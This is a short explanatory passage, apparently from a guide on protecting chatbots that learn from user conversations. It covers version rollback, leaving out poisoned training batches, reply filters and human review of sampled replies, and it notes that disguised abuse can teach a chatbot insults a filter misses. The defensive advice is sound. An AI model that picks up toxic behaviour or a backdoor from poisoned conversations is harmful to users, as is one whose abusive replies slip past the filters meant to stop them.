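The developer should keep the last approved version and a record of which conversations each later version learned from. If a new version is toxic, the developer can restore the old one within minutes and investigate the latest batch of conversations. The next update should start from the restored version, because further training of the toxic one might not remove a backdoor. It should also leave out the suspect conversations, because training on the same batch again would bring the problem back.

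Finally, a filter should check each reply before the user sees it and replace any it flags with a safe alternative. This protects users from some of what the earlier checks missed, but disguised abuse can teach a chatbot insults that the filter doesn't recognise either. People should therefore read a random sample of replies after every release, since BlenderBot 3's users reported only about a tenth of its inappropriate replies.
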